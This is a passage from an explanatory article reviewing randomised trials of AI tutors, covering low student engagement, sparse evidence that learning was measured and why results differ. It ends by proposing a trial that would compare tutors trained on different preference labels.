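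The way students used Khanmigo may explain this result. According to the message records, 96% of students wrote to it at least once in the second year, but the typical student did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

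In two other trials with about 350 children, schools set aside two half-hour sessions a week for an AI reading tutor, but the children used it very little, according to Stanford SCALE's *Study*. Scientific Frontline's *Researchers Explore How AI Could Shape the Future of Student Learning* (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins trial of a chatbot meant to coach students. Many asked it for information instead, and their final scores were no different from the comparison group's.

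These results show a limit to what improving RLHF could achieve on its own, because even a tutor trained to ask excellent questions cannot help a student who never writes to it.

### How few studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues also recorded the strongest claim about learners that each of their 88 studies supports. In 76 studies (86%), the evidence supports claims about at least the quality of the teaching, but only ten (11%) measure learning in real students and one tests transfer or retention.

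A study that builds a simulated student or an automatic judge need not measure learning, so these figures are not failure rates. But even among the 62 studies closer to teaching, which give a tutor an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measure learning. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, and that the results depend on how the tutor teaches, whether students engage with it, what the alternative is, and when researchers test the students.

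Until recently, the evidence for schoolchildren was even thinner. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers available by October 2025 and judged that 20 gave strong causal evidence. None of those 20 measured effects on US school students. The Tennessee trial has since filled part of that gap. By November 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* listed 166 randomised trials, though many test something other than a tutor, such as tools for teachers.

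### Why the results conflict

The trials differ most clearly in how tutoring began. Eedi's platform opened a chat whenever a student made a mistake, and the Harvard researchers scheduled each session. In Tennessee and Maryland, students had to ask for help themselves. Trials with compulsory sessions measure the effect of being tutored, while the others measure the effect of being offered a tutor, an offer most students ignored. Such low use explains small effects but not a large negative one, which is another reason to be careful with the Maryland result.

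The trials also compared the AI tutors with different alternatives. Study mode was compared with a search engine, LearnLM with hints and human tutors, and Khanmigo with sessions that often used other practice software. An AI tutor will look better against a fixed hint than against a good teacher. A test on the lesson students have just finished will also tend to show larger effects than a district exam covering months of work, so the doubling at Harvard and the 0.06 standard deviations in Tennessee do not measure the same thing.

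Whether a tutor withholds answers only partly explains the results of these trials. Instructions to withhold solutions prevented most of the harm in the Turkish trial, and the Maryland assistant normally answered directly. But Khanmigo also withheld answers, and its effect was hard to detect. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that restricting access to a tutor lowered test scores. They gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor throughout, or a textbook with a tutor that became available only after a period of independent reading. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 higher than those who had to read first. The students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance, so they had a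 reason to ask for explanations.

A course's requirements for students may matter as much as the tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle-school students in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They varied whether practice software included AI help and, separately, whether students had to master a skill before moving on. Students with AI help answered fewer questions but got more of them right. FutureEd reports that on a test a week later, students with both AI help and the mastery rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than students with conventional software.

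None of these explanations involves RLHF. Tutors built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had both gone through preference training, appear in the best and the worst of these results. The setting can evidently matter more than the training, but it is still unknown how much the training matters when the setting stays the same.

### A trial that would isolate the training signal

To find out, researchers would have to make several tutors from one language model that has finished imitation training. They could collect one set of paired replies to students' messages and get three sets of labels for it: one from ordinary raters choosing the reply they prefer, one from experienced teachers choosing the reply they think will teach more, and one from a model that predicts students' later answers. Training a copy of the language model on each set of labels, by the same method, would give three tutors that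 differ only in the labels used. A fourth copy, with no preference training, would show whether any of the labels helped.

The trained copies should all have about the same KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise a tutor might do worse because developers had optimised it harder, and researchers could not tell that apart from the effect of a worse reward signal.

Researchers would then randomly assign students in the same course, on the same website, to the four tutors. The site should open the chat after a mistake, as Eedi's did, so that students use the tutor they have been assigned. Within each group, half the students could get a version of the tutor told to guide them, and half a version told only to be helpful. If the four tutors taught equally well with good instructions, developers could write better prompts without changing the training.

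The main result would be students' scores on a test of new problems, taken without help several weeks later. Students should also rate their tutor. If they gave the highest ratings to the tutor trained on ordinary preferences but learned less from it than from the one trained on teachers' labels, there would be a strong case against using ordinary preferences. An experiment in Stanford SCALE's list provides weak evidence that this could happen. Programming students who had to reflect before receiving a hint wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints.

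Such a trial is feasible for a large platform. Khan Academy already changes one feature of Khanmigo at a time and checks whether students get the next problem right without help. Adding a summary of the student's recent work improved this measure by 3.4% across 608,000 conversations. The same system could assign students to differently trained models, although the delayed test would take extra work. An outside researcher would find it harder to get a starting model that hasn't already been trained on teaching data, because companies now mix this data into their general models, as Google does with Gemini.

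The number of students a trial needs depends heavily on how much they use the tutor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two tutors, researchers would need about 700 students per tutor. A good pretest could halve that number. But if only a third of the students used their tutor and the rest ignored it, the average difference would shrink to 0.05, and researchers would need about 6,300 students per tutor.
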